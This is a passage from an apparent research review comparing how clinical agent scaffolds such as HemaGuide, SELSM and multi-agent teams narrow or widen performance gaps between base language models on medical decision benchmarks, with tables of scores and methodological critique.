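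The models in the scaffold also differed in safety. Averaged over the six models, the share of cases with invented content fell from 33.6% to 20.6% with the scaffold, and the share with an omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. DeepSeek-R1's rates in the scaffold were 10.9% and 14.7%, so the other five models must have averaged about 23% and 26%, roughly twice as high.

Yan and colleagues did find that advice from DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the performance gap between doctors. When 12 physicians assessed new patients, those who saw the advice chose the right treatment in 88.6% of cases, compared with 73.1% for those who did not. Junior doctors from other specialties improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. This comparison used only one base model, so it doesn't show how much the choice of model matters.

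### Variation within a model and between models

In the blood cancer study, Zoller and colleagues tested an agent called HemaGuide, which supplies far more information than the stroke scaffold. The base model first sorts the doctors' notes into nine labeled sections and restates the clinical question. The case then goes to one of three modes:

- Guideline mode puts the treatment flowchart for the patient's disease into the model's input.
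- Advanced mode adds similar patients from a store of more than 2,000 earlier tumor board discussions, along with published studies and conference abstracts.
- Molecular mode looks up the patient's mutations in eight databases and adds up points under a published standard to judge whether each one drives the cancer.

Ordinary code writes the literature queries and sends cases with genetic data to molecular mode. The base model chooses between the other two modes, ranks the retrieved evidence and writes the recommendation, so a weak model can still make mistakes at several steps.

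Zoller and colleagues tested six base models: two commercial OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano), two open OpenAI models (GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B), and two open Qwen3 models (with 80 billion and 32 billion parameters). Each model worked on 45 difficult cases, 15 each of leukemia, lymphoma and plasma cell disorders such as myeloma, both with and without HemaGuide. Four raters, who did not know which system had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: agreement with the tumor board, compliance with guidelines, use of the patient's history, quality of reasoning, clinical usefulness, and consistency over three runs. Zoller and colleagues call the raters expert hematologists in the results section, but according to the methods section they were resident physicians in their first to fifth years of training.

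In the text, Zoller and colleagues give averages for both conditions for only one base model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose average rose from 3.21 to 4.22. A chart shows the averages for the other five, and a supplementary table lists the individual ratings for all six. The paper does not report a measure of the spread between models, so it has to be calculated from those scores.

The two reported falls in variability are both within a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. The first is in the standard deviation given with the model's average score, which measures how far apart its six dimension scores are. It fell from 0.39 to 0.063. Plain models tended to give the same answer on every run, so they scored high on consistency even when that answer disagreed with the tumor board. HemaGuide mainly raised the low dimensions, which brought the six scores closer together. The second fall is in the differences between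 the 45 patients.

Neither figure limits the gap between models. Suppose one base model in the scaffold scored exactly 4.2 for every patient on every dimension, and another scored exactly 3.2. Each model's scores would have no variation, but the first would still score a full point higher on a five-point scale.

The significance test for GPT-OSS-120B (P = 0.0015) has a similar limitation. It compares six pairs of average scores, one pair for each rating dimension, taken over all patients and raters. The small P value means the improvement was fairly even across the dimensions, but it does not show how much the result would change with other patients. The dimensions also overlap, since a recommendation that contradicts the tumor board is likely to lose marks for guideline compliance and usefulness as well.

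Another experiment by the same team gives better evidence that HemaGuide improves the advice, because it compares scores patient by patient. On 15 cases from each of three disease groups, GPT-OSS-120B did significantly better with HemaGuide than alone in every group (P ≤ 0.0021). Its median number of correct recommendations per group ranged from 11.5 to 12.75 out of 15 with HemaGuide and from 3.5 to 7.5 alone. GPT-5-mini alone scored 3.75 to 7.5. The open model in a scaffold therefore outscored the commercial model without one, but the comparison did not include GPT-5-mini in the scaffold, so it gives no spread ratio.

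Zoller and colleagues describe the pattern across the six models only in words. The smaller open models gained the most from HemaGuide, and the best commercial models gained less than the open ones. If the models that gained most also scored lowest without HemaGuide, which is plausible for the smallest ones, then HemaGuide narrowed the differences between models, consistent with the claim.

This is less clear for the better models. Plain GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B gave about the same number of correct recommendations, so there was little gap to close. In HemaGuide, GPT-OSS-120B received the highest ratings of all six, so the scaffold may have created a gap between the two. The commercial models were also small versions of GPT-5, so the experiment did not test whether HemaGuide would bring an open model closer to the strongest commercial ones.

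Two larger tests compared HemaGuide's recommendations with tumor boards' decisions. At a hospital in Munich, two hematologists found agreement in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%). The other test was a one-month silent trial in Heidelberg, where HemaGuide was developed. The system processed each case the day before the tumor board met, and the doctors did not see its advice. It agreed with the board in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%.

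Zoller and colleagues do not name the base model for either test. It was probably GPT-OSS-120B, which they used in their deployment-oriented configuration and which matches the 120-billion-parameter model in their local installation. Each test used a single configuration, and neither included a plain model. The results support using that configuration, but they do not show that another base model would also reach 82%.

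HemaGuide's store of earlier cases came from the same department as the tumor board decisions used to score the 45-case comparison, so some of the improvement there might come from copying local habits. (The software excludes records of the patient under discussion.) However, agreement stayed high in the Munich test without any adjustment to the system, so local habits are unlikely to explain most of HemaGuide's performance.

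Agreement of 100% is also an unrealistic target. In the Munich test, 57.3% of the disagreements concerned a different treatment that was still consistent with guidelines, which leaves about 43 of the 555 cases with a more serious disagreement. Two base models with the same agreement rate could differ in how many of their disagreements are harmless.

### Models that run their own searches

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* tested five language models as agents on 72 patients, 18 from each of the four stages of the disease. Each agent could search the web and PubMed, a database of medical articles, and chose what to search for. It had no curated flowcharts or store of earlier cases.

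Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a list of scoring criteria for each patient, based on the summary and the doctors' actual decisions. The lists contained 1,147 criteria in total, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for undesirable content. A grading model then checked which criteria each answer met. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible.

The study tested the plain model and six scaffolds. Three scaffolds gave a single model search tools. In the fourth, a coordinating agent divided the work among four fixed specialist agents, one each for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further examinations. The fifth added a fact checker to this team. The sixth kept the fact checker but let the coordinator create its own specialists. The scores in the table are sums of the published scores for the four areas of treatment. For the best combination,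 this sum is 0.595, and the reported overall score is 0.594. Dashes mark combinations left out of the study, mainly because of cost.

| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Range of the Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.527 | 0.545 | 0.119 |
| Web search | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.569 | – | 0.177 |
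| PubMed search | 0.362 | 0.501 | 0.548 | 0.564 | – | 0.186 |
| PubMed search with full articles | 0.399 | 0.504 | 0.545 | – | – | 0.146 |
| Fixed specialists | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.519 | – | – | 0.054 |
| Fixed specialists and fact checker | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.584 | – | – | 0.179 |
| Self-chosen specialists and fact checker | 0.431 | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.577 | 0.595 | 0.150 |

All five models ran both without the scaffold and with it, where they chose their own specialists. Each scored higher with the scaffold, but the range of scores across models grew from 0.140 to 0.164, a spread ratio of 1.17. Claude's result without the scaffold looks odd because it received no points for further examinations and unusually many for radiotherapy. The range still grew when Claude was excluded, with a ratio of 1.23.

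Search tools widened the gap between models most clearly. With PubMed search, GPT-5.5 gained 0.037 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.024, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.043. Web search showed the same pattern, though Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less. The standard error of the best combination's overall score is 0.025, so some individual changes may be noise. But five of the six scaffolds widened the range among the Gemini models, with spread ratios between 1.23 and 1.56.

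The exception is the team of fixed specialists, with a ratio of 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.064 from it, mostly on drug treatment, while the two stronger Gemini models lost a little. A fixed division of labor makes the model cover every area of treatment, which should help a model that would otherwise leave some out. Adding a fact checker reversed the effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.065 higher than it had with the same team without the checker, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost its entire gain. If the fact checker ran on the same base model as the rest of the agent, as the design suggests, a weak model may have replaced correct advice with its own mistakes.

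No scaffold raised the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, above 0.469, which is lower than every other model's score without a scaffold. In the stroke study, by contrast, four of the five smaller models scored higher with the scaffold than DeepSeek-R1 did without it.

The breast cancer results are more reassuring for a clinic choosing among the newest models, because the choice hardly affected the score. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within 0.021 of each other as plain models and within 0.018 with self-chosen specialists.

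These rankings are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models tested, wrote the scoring criteria, which may favor its way of answering. It had web and PubMed search when it wrote them, so they may also favor agents that find the same articles. Advice that scored well could still be unsafe. An oncologist who reviewed ten answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash with self-chosen specialists found 15 wrong recommendations and 12 missing ones.

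### What could explain the different results

The agents in the breast cancer study left the most decisions to the base model. It had to detect when it lacked information, write a good query, judge the sources and apply them to the patient. HemaGuide's software does much of this work and supplies a flowchart written for the patient's disease. This difference could explain why small models seem to have gained most from HemaGuide, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often did worse with search tools.

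The stroke results fit this explanation less well. That scaffold prescribed every step and did not require the base model to choose tools, but the gap on treatment remained. This is probably because the scaffold told the models which questions to ask but left them to answer from the patient's record and their own knowledge. If the models differ mainly in how well they read scan reports and weigh contraindications, a list of steps will not narrow the gap. HemaGuide, by contrast, adds knowledge that a small model is more likely to lack.

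But added knowledge does not always narrow the gap between models. *PHENO-RAG* compared eight models on 489 real clinical notes on liver cancer, under several conditions with and without retrieved guidelines, worked examples and structured notes, and scored them against the recommendations of a team of specialists. Exact matches rose from 18.2% in its worst condition to 66.9% in its best for GPT-OSS-120B, from 16.2% to 63.0% for Llama-3-70B, and from 8.0% to 33.3% for the much smaller Falcon-7B. The gap between the best and worst of these three models grew from 10.2 points to 33.6, and it also grew in log-odds, while the two larger models stayed within four points of each other. Falcon-7B may have been too weak to apply the guidelines it received, which fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex scaffold.

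The stroke and liver cancer studies counted correct decisions, while HemaGuide's average rating includes the quality of the reasoning and the consistency of repeated answers. Because HemaGuide is built to produce a documented rationale, some of its higher marks may be due to presentation. Raters could also have guessed which answers came from the agent, since those answers referred to flowcharts and earlier patients. If presentation improved most in the smaller models, the ratings would show the gap between models narrowing more than a count of correct treatments would.

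GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were both tested in the stroke and blood cancer studies, which allows a more direct comparison of the two scaffolds. With the stroke scaffold, the gap between them on treatment grew from 26.0 to 28.4 points. The ratings of agreement with the tumor board in HemaGuide's supplementary table would show whether the gap between the two models narrowed when the scaffold supplied flowcharts and earlier cases.

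## Experiments scored on medical benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Medical benchmarks range from exam questions to simulated hospital record systems. They resemble hospital work less closely than the patient cases in the previous section, but researchers can run many models on them and compare the results directly. Some scaffolds narrowed the gap in scores between base models, but giving models a large library of calculators almost quadrupled it.

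### A search for missing evidence

In *ClinicalAgents*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that a scaffold narrows the gap between language models. They used MedChain, a benchmark that takes each patient through five stages: referral to a department, ordering tests, interpreting the results, diagnosis and treatment. Their main test covered 2,023 cases that include medical images.

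In their scaffold, the base model repeatedly chooses whether to call a specialist agent, search a memory, return to an earlier stage or stop. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which means it picks out the most promising actions, simulates several continuations of each and compares the rewards. An action earns a reward if it reduces missing evidence or raises confidence in the leading diagnosis.

The memory contains guidelines and earlier cases. If similar patients had an important finding that the current evidence lacks, the scaffold flags it. But the base model identifies what is missing and rates its own confidence, so a weak model can misdirect the search.

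The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Base model | Plain | Scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuaTuoGPT-o1-7B | 0.3454 | 0.4330 | 0.0876 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4321 | 0.4925 | 0.0604 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.4487 | 0.4879 | 0.0392 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4521 | 0.5107 | 0.0586 |
| Range, all four models | 0.1067 | 0.0777 | |
| Range without HuaTuoGPT | 0.0200 | 0.0228 | |
| Range on shared tasks, all four models | 0.1147 | 0.0838 | |
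| Range on shared tasks without HuaTuoGPT | 0.0280 | 0.0243 | |

Most of the range comes from HuaTuoGPT, a medical model with only 7 billion parameters. Among the other three models, the range of the published averages rises slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0228. However, those averages do not cover the same tasks, because HuaTuoGPT and DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images and their averages leave out the image-interpretation stage. On the five scores that all the models have, the range without HuaTuoGPT falls slightly instead. Changes of 0.003 or 0.004 are too small to interpret, since chance can easily move a single accuracy score by 0.01 with this number of cases. The averages therefore show a small model catching up with three large ones, but nothing clear about the differences among the large ones.

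The separate scores are more favorable to the claim. Among the three large models, the range shrank on four of the five shared scores, including diagnosis (from 0.083 to 0.055) and treatment (from 0.072 to 0.056). It grew only on test ordering, from 0.100 to 0.110. The averages partly hide this because the models' differences partly cancel. Plain GPT-5.2 was the best at ordering tests, and plain Qwen3-VL was the best at choosing treatments. A hospital that wanted help with one of these stages would care more about that stage's range.

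HuaTuoGPT caught up mainly on referral accuracy and test ordering, where it gained 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.03 in diagnosis and 0.04 in treatment. Referral and test scores depend on matching the benchmark's list of departments or examinations. The scaffold's earlier cases come from the same benchmark, so the small model may have learned from them which names and combinations are scored as correct. If so, the gap between models would narrow less at a hospital that refers patients and orders tests differently.

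According to Ge and colleagues, the plain models in this experiment worked through the five stages in a fixed order, with each answer passed on to the next prompt. The comparison therefore measures what the search and the memory add to a simple sequence of prompts. A single prompt covering all five stages might have produced a different range.

### A library of calculators

The gap between models widened sharply in an older experiment. *AgentMD*, published in October 2025, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 350 multiple-choice questions that require a clinical risk calculation. The plain models were prompted to reason step by step, while the agents could also use the library of 2,164 calculators.

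| Base model | Plain | With calculators | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.321 | 0.546 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4 | 0.409 | 0.877 | 0.468 |
| Gap | 0.088 | 0.331 | |

The spread ratio is 3.8. The gap also grew in log-odds, from 0.38 to 1.78. GPT-3.5 made 1.15 times as many errors as GPT-4 when neither had the calculators, and 3.7 times as many when both did. GPT-3.5 with the calculators still did better than GPT-4 without them, as a weaker model with a scaffold did in the stroke study, but GPT-4 gained more from the calculators.

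Part of the widening came from the choice of calculator. A search program first retrieved ten candidates from the library, and the base model then picked one. GPT-4 picked the right calculator for 82.3% of the questions and GPT-3.5 for 66.3%. The search program's first suggestion was right 72.3% of the time. A scaffold that always used that suggestion would have removed this difference between the models, giving GPT-3.5 the right calculator more often and GPT-4 less often.

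The models were 16 points apart in choosing calculators but 33 points apart in their final answers. GPT-3.5 therefore probably also made more mistakes entering the patient's values or interpreting the result. Theory predicts this pattern when a tool does the arithmetic but the model does the surrounding steps.

In the cardiovascular experiment by Imrie and colleagues, calculators had the opposite effect and closed a six-point gap. Their two models were much closer in ability, and their agents handled two well-known scores instead of thousands of calculators. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of agents that use libraries of reusable procedures, offers a possible explanation. Common but non-obvious procedures tend to help weaker models more, while rare, specialized ones can help stronger models more if weaker models cannot find the right one. The library in *AgentMD* contains many rare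 calculators. The researchers randomly sampled 50 from outside the most cited ones and could not find an online version of 96% of them.

The same survey describes several studies in which weaker base models had larger relative gains. It treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the studies used different scaffolds and defined gains differently. Relative gains can also mislead, as they did in the stroke study.

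The size of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer and choose tools more reliably. Current models may still differ in how well they perform the remaining steps.

### Rules learned from practice

A scaffold can also supply advice on how to use a particular computer system. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 300 tasks. Some tasks involve finding information in a patient's record, and others require an action such as ordering a drug.

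The SELSM scaffold first lets an agent practice in the simulator, usually three times per training task. A separate model, DeepSeek V3.2, grades every step and turns it into a general rule, for example on how to calculate a patient's age. During the test, the scaffold looks for earlier tasks similar to the current one, finds the most similar situation within them and adds the rule from that situation to the base model's input.

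Yang and colleagues compared SELSM with two other memory systems, ExpeL and A-Mem. All three ran with the same base models, which are small enough that a hospital could run them itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Base model | No memory | SELSM | ExpeL | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.7 | 71.3 | 58.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
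| GLM4-32B | 23.7 | 51.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Range | 27.7 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 28.0 |

SELSM narrowed the range by about a quarter in percentage points and by slightly more in log-odds. The weakest model gained the most, which the researchers take as a sign that the rules compensate for weak reasoning. But ExpeL widened the range among the same models on the same tasks, because it helped the two Qwen models and slightly hurt GLM4-32B. A-Mem left the range almost unchanged but lowered the average score from 41.2% to 30.4%, so a scaffold can have a spread ratio close to 1 and still make performance much worse.

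The narrowing with SELSM depends on including GLM4-32B. The gap between the two Qwen models grew from 2.7 points without a memory to 11.0 points with SELSM. Their ranking also reversed, so a hospital that chose between them before adding SELSM would have picked the wrong one.

The range across the three models also changed in opposite directions on the two kinds of task. On tasks that require an action, it fell from 35.3 to 19.3 points, and GLM4-32B rose from 16.7% to 60.7%. On requests for information, the range grew from 22.0 to 28.0 points. Yang and colleagues attribute GLM4-32B's low initial score on action tasks largely to difficulty following the required format, so part of its gain may come only from better formatting. Even with SELSM, 24.3% of its tasks ended with an invalid command.

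Even without a memory, every model in this experiment could send commands to the record system and read the replies, because the tasks are impossible otherwise. The results therefore show how adding a memory to an existing scaffold changes the spread. The experiment did not test the effect of giving a scaffold to a plain model.

### Emergency patients and models that reason at length

Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, found that their scaffold, Vivaldi, narrowed some differences between language models and widened others. They tested it on records from emergency department visits, with measurements of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, temperature and oxygen over time. Vivaldi imitates an emergency team. A triage agent runs standard calculations and sets warning thresholds for the patient, a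 doctor agent forms hypotheses, a consultant agent criticizes them, and a coding agent writes programs for further analysis. A final agent writes the assessment.

Six clinical experts rated explanations from five base models, with and without the scaffold. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for relevance to the patient and for trust:

| Base model | Relevance, plain | Relevance, scaffold | Trust, plain | Trust, scaffold |
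|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 81.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.2 | 85.0 | 92.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.0 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 92.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 85.0 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Range | 11.2 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 18.2 |

The range also grew for factual accuracy (from 5.0 to 18.2 points) and for how well the evidence supported the conclusions (from 9.4 to 14.4). The scaffold helped Llama and MedGemma, which had the lowest relevance ratings without it, but it lowered the ratings of Gemini and Claude so much that the order reversed. Gabrielli and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude as "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They suggest that an imposed division of labor can distract such models from the most important facts.

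There are too few ratings to establish this. The 109 reviews covered ten combinations of model and condition, or about 11 each, and individual ratings typically varied by around 20 points. With so few reviews, the average ratings of five equally good models would range over about 14 points by chance. The ranges for the plain models are all below that, and those for the agents are at most nine points above it.

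The study also compared the models' estimates with recorded or calculated values, but it reports only averages for the thinking models and for the remaining three. One task was to assign the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The score was F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Without the scaffold, the thinking models scored 61.0 and the others 40.7. With it, the thinking models scored 64.6 and the others 65.4, so the gap shrank from 20.3 points to 0.8.

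Ordinary code calculated values with a fixed formula, such as average blood pressure, and the errors of both groups fell to zero. For pain, which the agents had to estimate from indirect signs, the difference between the groups' average errors doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 points on a ten-point scale. Both results fit the theory of when tools narrow the gap, but the theory does not explain the result for the severity index, which the base models still had to judge themselves. The calculations and repeated review probably helped the weaker group more on that index, although averages for two groups cannot show whether the models within each group also became more alike.

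### Hard questions and scores below chance

In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaffolds without tools or guidelines still help reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps. They collected 862 hard multiple-choice exam questions from eight medical datasets. Their results allow a comparison of GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary small model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, under three conditions. In the multi-persona method, one model plays several characters with different points of view.

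| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 11.0% | 27.8% | 16.8 points |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 19.7% | 32.7% | 13.0 points |
| Multi-persona method | 20.0% | 34.1% | 14.1 points |

The gap shrank by three or four points, with spread ratios of 0.77 and 0.84. But how Shao and colleagues chose the questions could have caused this. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly, and both models in the table were among those tested. Some of a model's failures on such questions are bad luck, and not all of it recurs when the model answers again with a different prompt, so the score rises even if the new method is no better.

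GPT-4o-mini's scores suggest that this effect was strong. The questions have between three and ten options, so random guessing would get roughly 20% right. The plain model scored only 11.0%, and the two methods raised its score by nine points, to about the level of guessing. This gain is therefore poor evidence that the methods improved its medical reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their selection is partly circular, and they leave tests of difficulty that do not depend on the models to future work.

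Their main conclusion is that reasoning models and scaffolds complement each other. The best result, 35.1%, came from o3-mini in MDAgents, a scaffold that adjusts the number of cooperating agents to the difficulty of the question. Scaffolds based on discussion between agents helped reasoning models most, which would widen the gap between them and ordinary models. The thinking models in Vivaldi also became slightly more accurate on triage severity. Their poor ratings there concerned explanations, so the two findings need not conflict.

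### Experiments that cannot show narrowing

Many medical benchmark studies lack some of the four scores that a spread ratio requires, however many cases they include.

Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, tested several models without a scaffold but only Llama-4 with one. The team includes Ferber from the oncology study. Their scaffold was OpenManus, a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files. They also wrote versions with medical instructions, and one with a tool for analyzing medical images. The table gives accuracy in percent. AgentClinic simulates a conversation between doctor and patient, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions.

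| Test | Plain Llama-4 | Original OpenManus | Best medical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 51.4 | 48.1 | 60.3 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 21.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| AgentClinic, images given at the start | 25.0 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| AgentClinic, images on request | 30.0 | 17.5 | 29.2 |
| The 862 hard questions | 23.2 | 30.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 5.0 | 8.6 | – |
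| Humanity's Last Exam, images | 10.3 | 5.2 | 15.5 |

The only statistically significant gain over plain Llama-4 was on the 862 hard questions that Shao and colleagues compiled. They did not use Llama-4 to select the questions, so bad luck in the selection is less likely to explain this gain. The other gains may be real but too small for these tests to detect. AgentClinic had only 214 exam cases, and for the hospital cases the article gives plain Llama-4's accuracy as 21.0% in a table and 24.0% in the text. OpenManus also used many times more tokens, the units of text that models process.

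On the hard questions, Llama-4 in OpenManus scored about the same as GPT-4.1 on its own (30.3% against 28.8%). GPT-4.1 never ran in OpenManus, where it might have gained as much as Llama-4 or more, so this comparison doesn't show whether the scaffold reduces the difference between the two models.

Failures to answer can distort a future comparison of models with and without a scaffold. Without one, GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on AgentClinic's exam cases, 50 points below Llama-4, although it did better than Llama-4 on the hard questions. In the image cases, for which the article gives figures, GPT-4.1 reached the 20-turn limit without a diagnosis more than 93% of the time. A scaffold that only forced every model to name a diagnosis would probably narrow this gap a great deal. To separate that effect from better medical reasoning, researchers would have to require a diagnosis from the models without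 a scaffold too.

The study by Xiang and colleagues has no plain scores. Its best model reached 0.9941 on a measure of factual similarity, close to the apparent maximum of 1, so a ceiling effect could explain the small gaps between base models. The scaffold also differed between models, because the smaller medical models ran locally without the part of the memory that depends on external retrieval.

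An experiment can show that large differences between models remain within a scaffold, even if it doesn't test the models without one. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 base models in one simple scaffold with the same 14 tools for reading and changing a hospital record. The 100 tasks come from real consultations between doctors and require an average of 27 tool calls. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 31.7%, DeepSeek V4-Pro 18.7% and Grok-4.20 5.3%.

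The scoring makes the models look further apart than they are on individual steps. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. If the checkpoints were independent and equally hard, a model that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of the tasks, and one that passed 65% would complete about 5%. A 24-point gap in checkpoints passed would therefore produce the observed 41-point gap in tasks completed. The 41-point gap is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to hand over whole tasks.

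In *PhysicianBench*, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, and only 12% involved finding data. The benchmark's scaffold has no guideline search, so it gives little help with the most common kind of failure. Some other mistakes look easier to prevent. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in their notes but never entered it in the record.

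A model without a scaffold cannot open the record or enter an order, so it would fail many of these tasks automatically. A more useful comparison would test the present scaffold against a version that adds guideline search or a check that every order in the notes also exists in the record. Running all 12 models with both versions would show whether the 41-point range shrinks.

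## What guidelines, tools and workflow each contribute

In an ablation, researchers add or remove one component of a system at a time and measure how the score changes. Doing this with a single base model shows which components raise accuracy, but researchers have to repeat it with several models to learn which components narrow the accuracy gap between them.

### Written guidelines

The Charlson Comorbidity Index adds up points for a patient's chronic diseases and age to predict the risk of death. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on calculating the index from the German diagnosis lists of 200 orthopedic patients. Each model worked once from the list alone and once with written scoring rules in the prompt. The models had no tools, so the comparison isolates the effect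 of the guideline text. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the score three clinicians had agreed on.

Borcard and colleagues conclude that the rules improved most of the open models and narrowed the gaps between models. But their tables give accuracy with and without the rules for only two models, the best open one and the best commercial one, and the gap between those two widened with the rules.

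| | Without rules | With rules | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 200 patients | 72.0% | 78.5% | +6.5 |
| GPT-5, all 200 patients | 74.5% | 69.5% | −5.0 |
| Gap | 2.5 points | 9.0 points | |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 50 sickest patients | 36% | 56% | +20 |
| GPT-5, 50 sickest patients | 46% | 34% | −12 |
| Gap | 10 points | 22 points | |

The rules also reversed the ranking of the two models. Chance could explain much of this, since an accuracy measured on 200 patients has a confidence interval of about six points on either side, and GPT-OSS-120B's improvement was not statistically significant. Ambiguous records are a less likely explanation, because when the clinicians re-examined every disagreement, the number of cases in which they upheld their own consensus over the model's score rose from 22 to 37 for GPT-5 and fell from 27 to 22 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, they knew which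 score came from the model, which may have biased them.

The published scores only put limits on the range across all 17 models. Without the rules, DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 34% and GPT-5 scored 74.5%, so the range was at least 40.5 points. With the rules, the best model scored 78.5%, so the range must have shrunk if the worst model scored above 38%. This is likely, because Borcard and colleagues report that the smaller Llama models improved substantially.

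The pattern fits the theory that guidelines narrow the gap between models when one lacks knowledge the other has. Between 42% and 58% of the disagreements came from misapplying the scoring rules, and at most 10% from arithmetic. Written rules should therefore help a model that doesn't know the index well, while a calculator would help little. Borcard and colleagues suggest that the commercial models already knew how to do the task. For such models, the extra text adds little and may mislead.

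Zoller and colleagues built HemaGuide, a blood cancer agent that combines guidelines with several other sources of knowledge. They tested 11 versions, from a plain model to the full agent, on 15 cases. Five cases involved patients whom the guidelines cover, mostly newly diagnosed, five were advanced, and five had genetic findings to interpret. Two hematologists scored each recommendation out of 10, and an average of at least 8 counted as correct. The plain model got none right and the full agent got 13 (86.7%).

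Each kind of case needed different components. The model solved all five guideline cases with flowcharts alone. It solved four of the five advanced cases when it received similar earlier patients, published studies and additional context about the case. With the full set of genetic tools, it solved all five molecular cases. Because there were only five cases of each kind, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%. The plain model's score of zero also looks unusually low, because plain GPT-OSS-120B solved between a quarter and a half of the cases in another of the team's tests.

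Zoller and colleagues report one ablation result for each version of HemaGuide, without separating the base models, so the ablation cannot show what narrows the gap between models. It does suggest that models should be most interchangeable when a flowchart settles the case, because the base model only has to follow it correctly. In an advanced case, the model must also weigh earlier patients against new studies, which leaves more room for differences in ability. When HemaGuide finds no sufficiently similar patient, it notifies the user and lets the base model answer without that evidence, so a hospital with unusual patients would depend more on its choice of model.

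### Tools and retrieval

A specialized tool may add nothing if the base model can already do the tool's job. *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the drug company Bayer uses to answer questions from databases of patient records. One group of tools translates questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The team's test had about 150 questions, each with a built-in trap. For example, a question about new cases of gout requires the agent to exclude patients who already had the disease. An answer passed if its reasoning avoided the trap. The team ran the test on records in their original format and again on records in a standardized format.

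The researchers measured what the SQL tools contributed by withholding them from Claude Sonnet 5, which then wrote the queries itself. Without the tools, accuracy on the original format went from 75% to 76% with a basic prompt and from 83% to 81% with a prompt to criticize its own work. On the standardized format, it rose from 75% to 84% with the basic prompt and from 82% to 84% with the self-criticism prompt. The agent made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tool calls without the SQL tools but finished sooner.

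The SQL tools contain language models, Claude Opus 4.8 for the standardized format and Gemini 3.6 Flash for the original one. Sonnet 5 could manage without the tools, but a weaker base model might not. If so, the tools would narrow the gap between the two by having a stronger model do work that the weaker one can't. The researchers withheld the tools only from Sonnet 5, so their results cannot confirm this. The choice of language model would still matter for such an agent, but it would include the choice of models inside the tools.

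A separate experiment measured how much retrieval contributed with three base models. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, built an agent that answers scientific questions from a research group's own collection of papers. It has about 45 tools for searching, reading whole papers and running calculations. The experiment used 199 multiple-choice biology questions whose source papers were in the collection. In simple retrieval, the software placed the five nearest documents in the prompt and the model answered immediately. The agent instead searched repeatedly, either in the local collection alone or also on the web and in scholarly databases. The table shows accuracy in percent.

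| Setup | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-OSS-20B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 33.7 | 38.7 | 40.7 | 7.0 |
| Simple retrieval | 12.6 | 21.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
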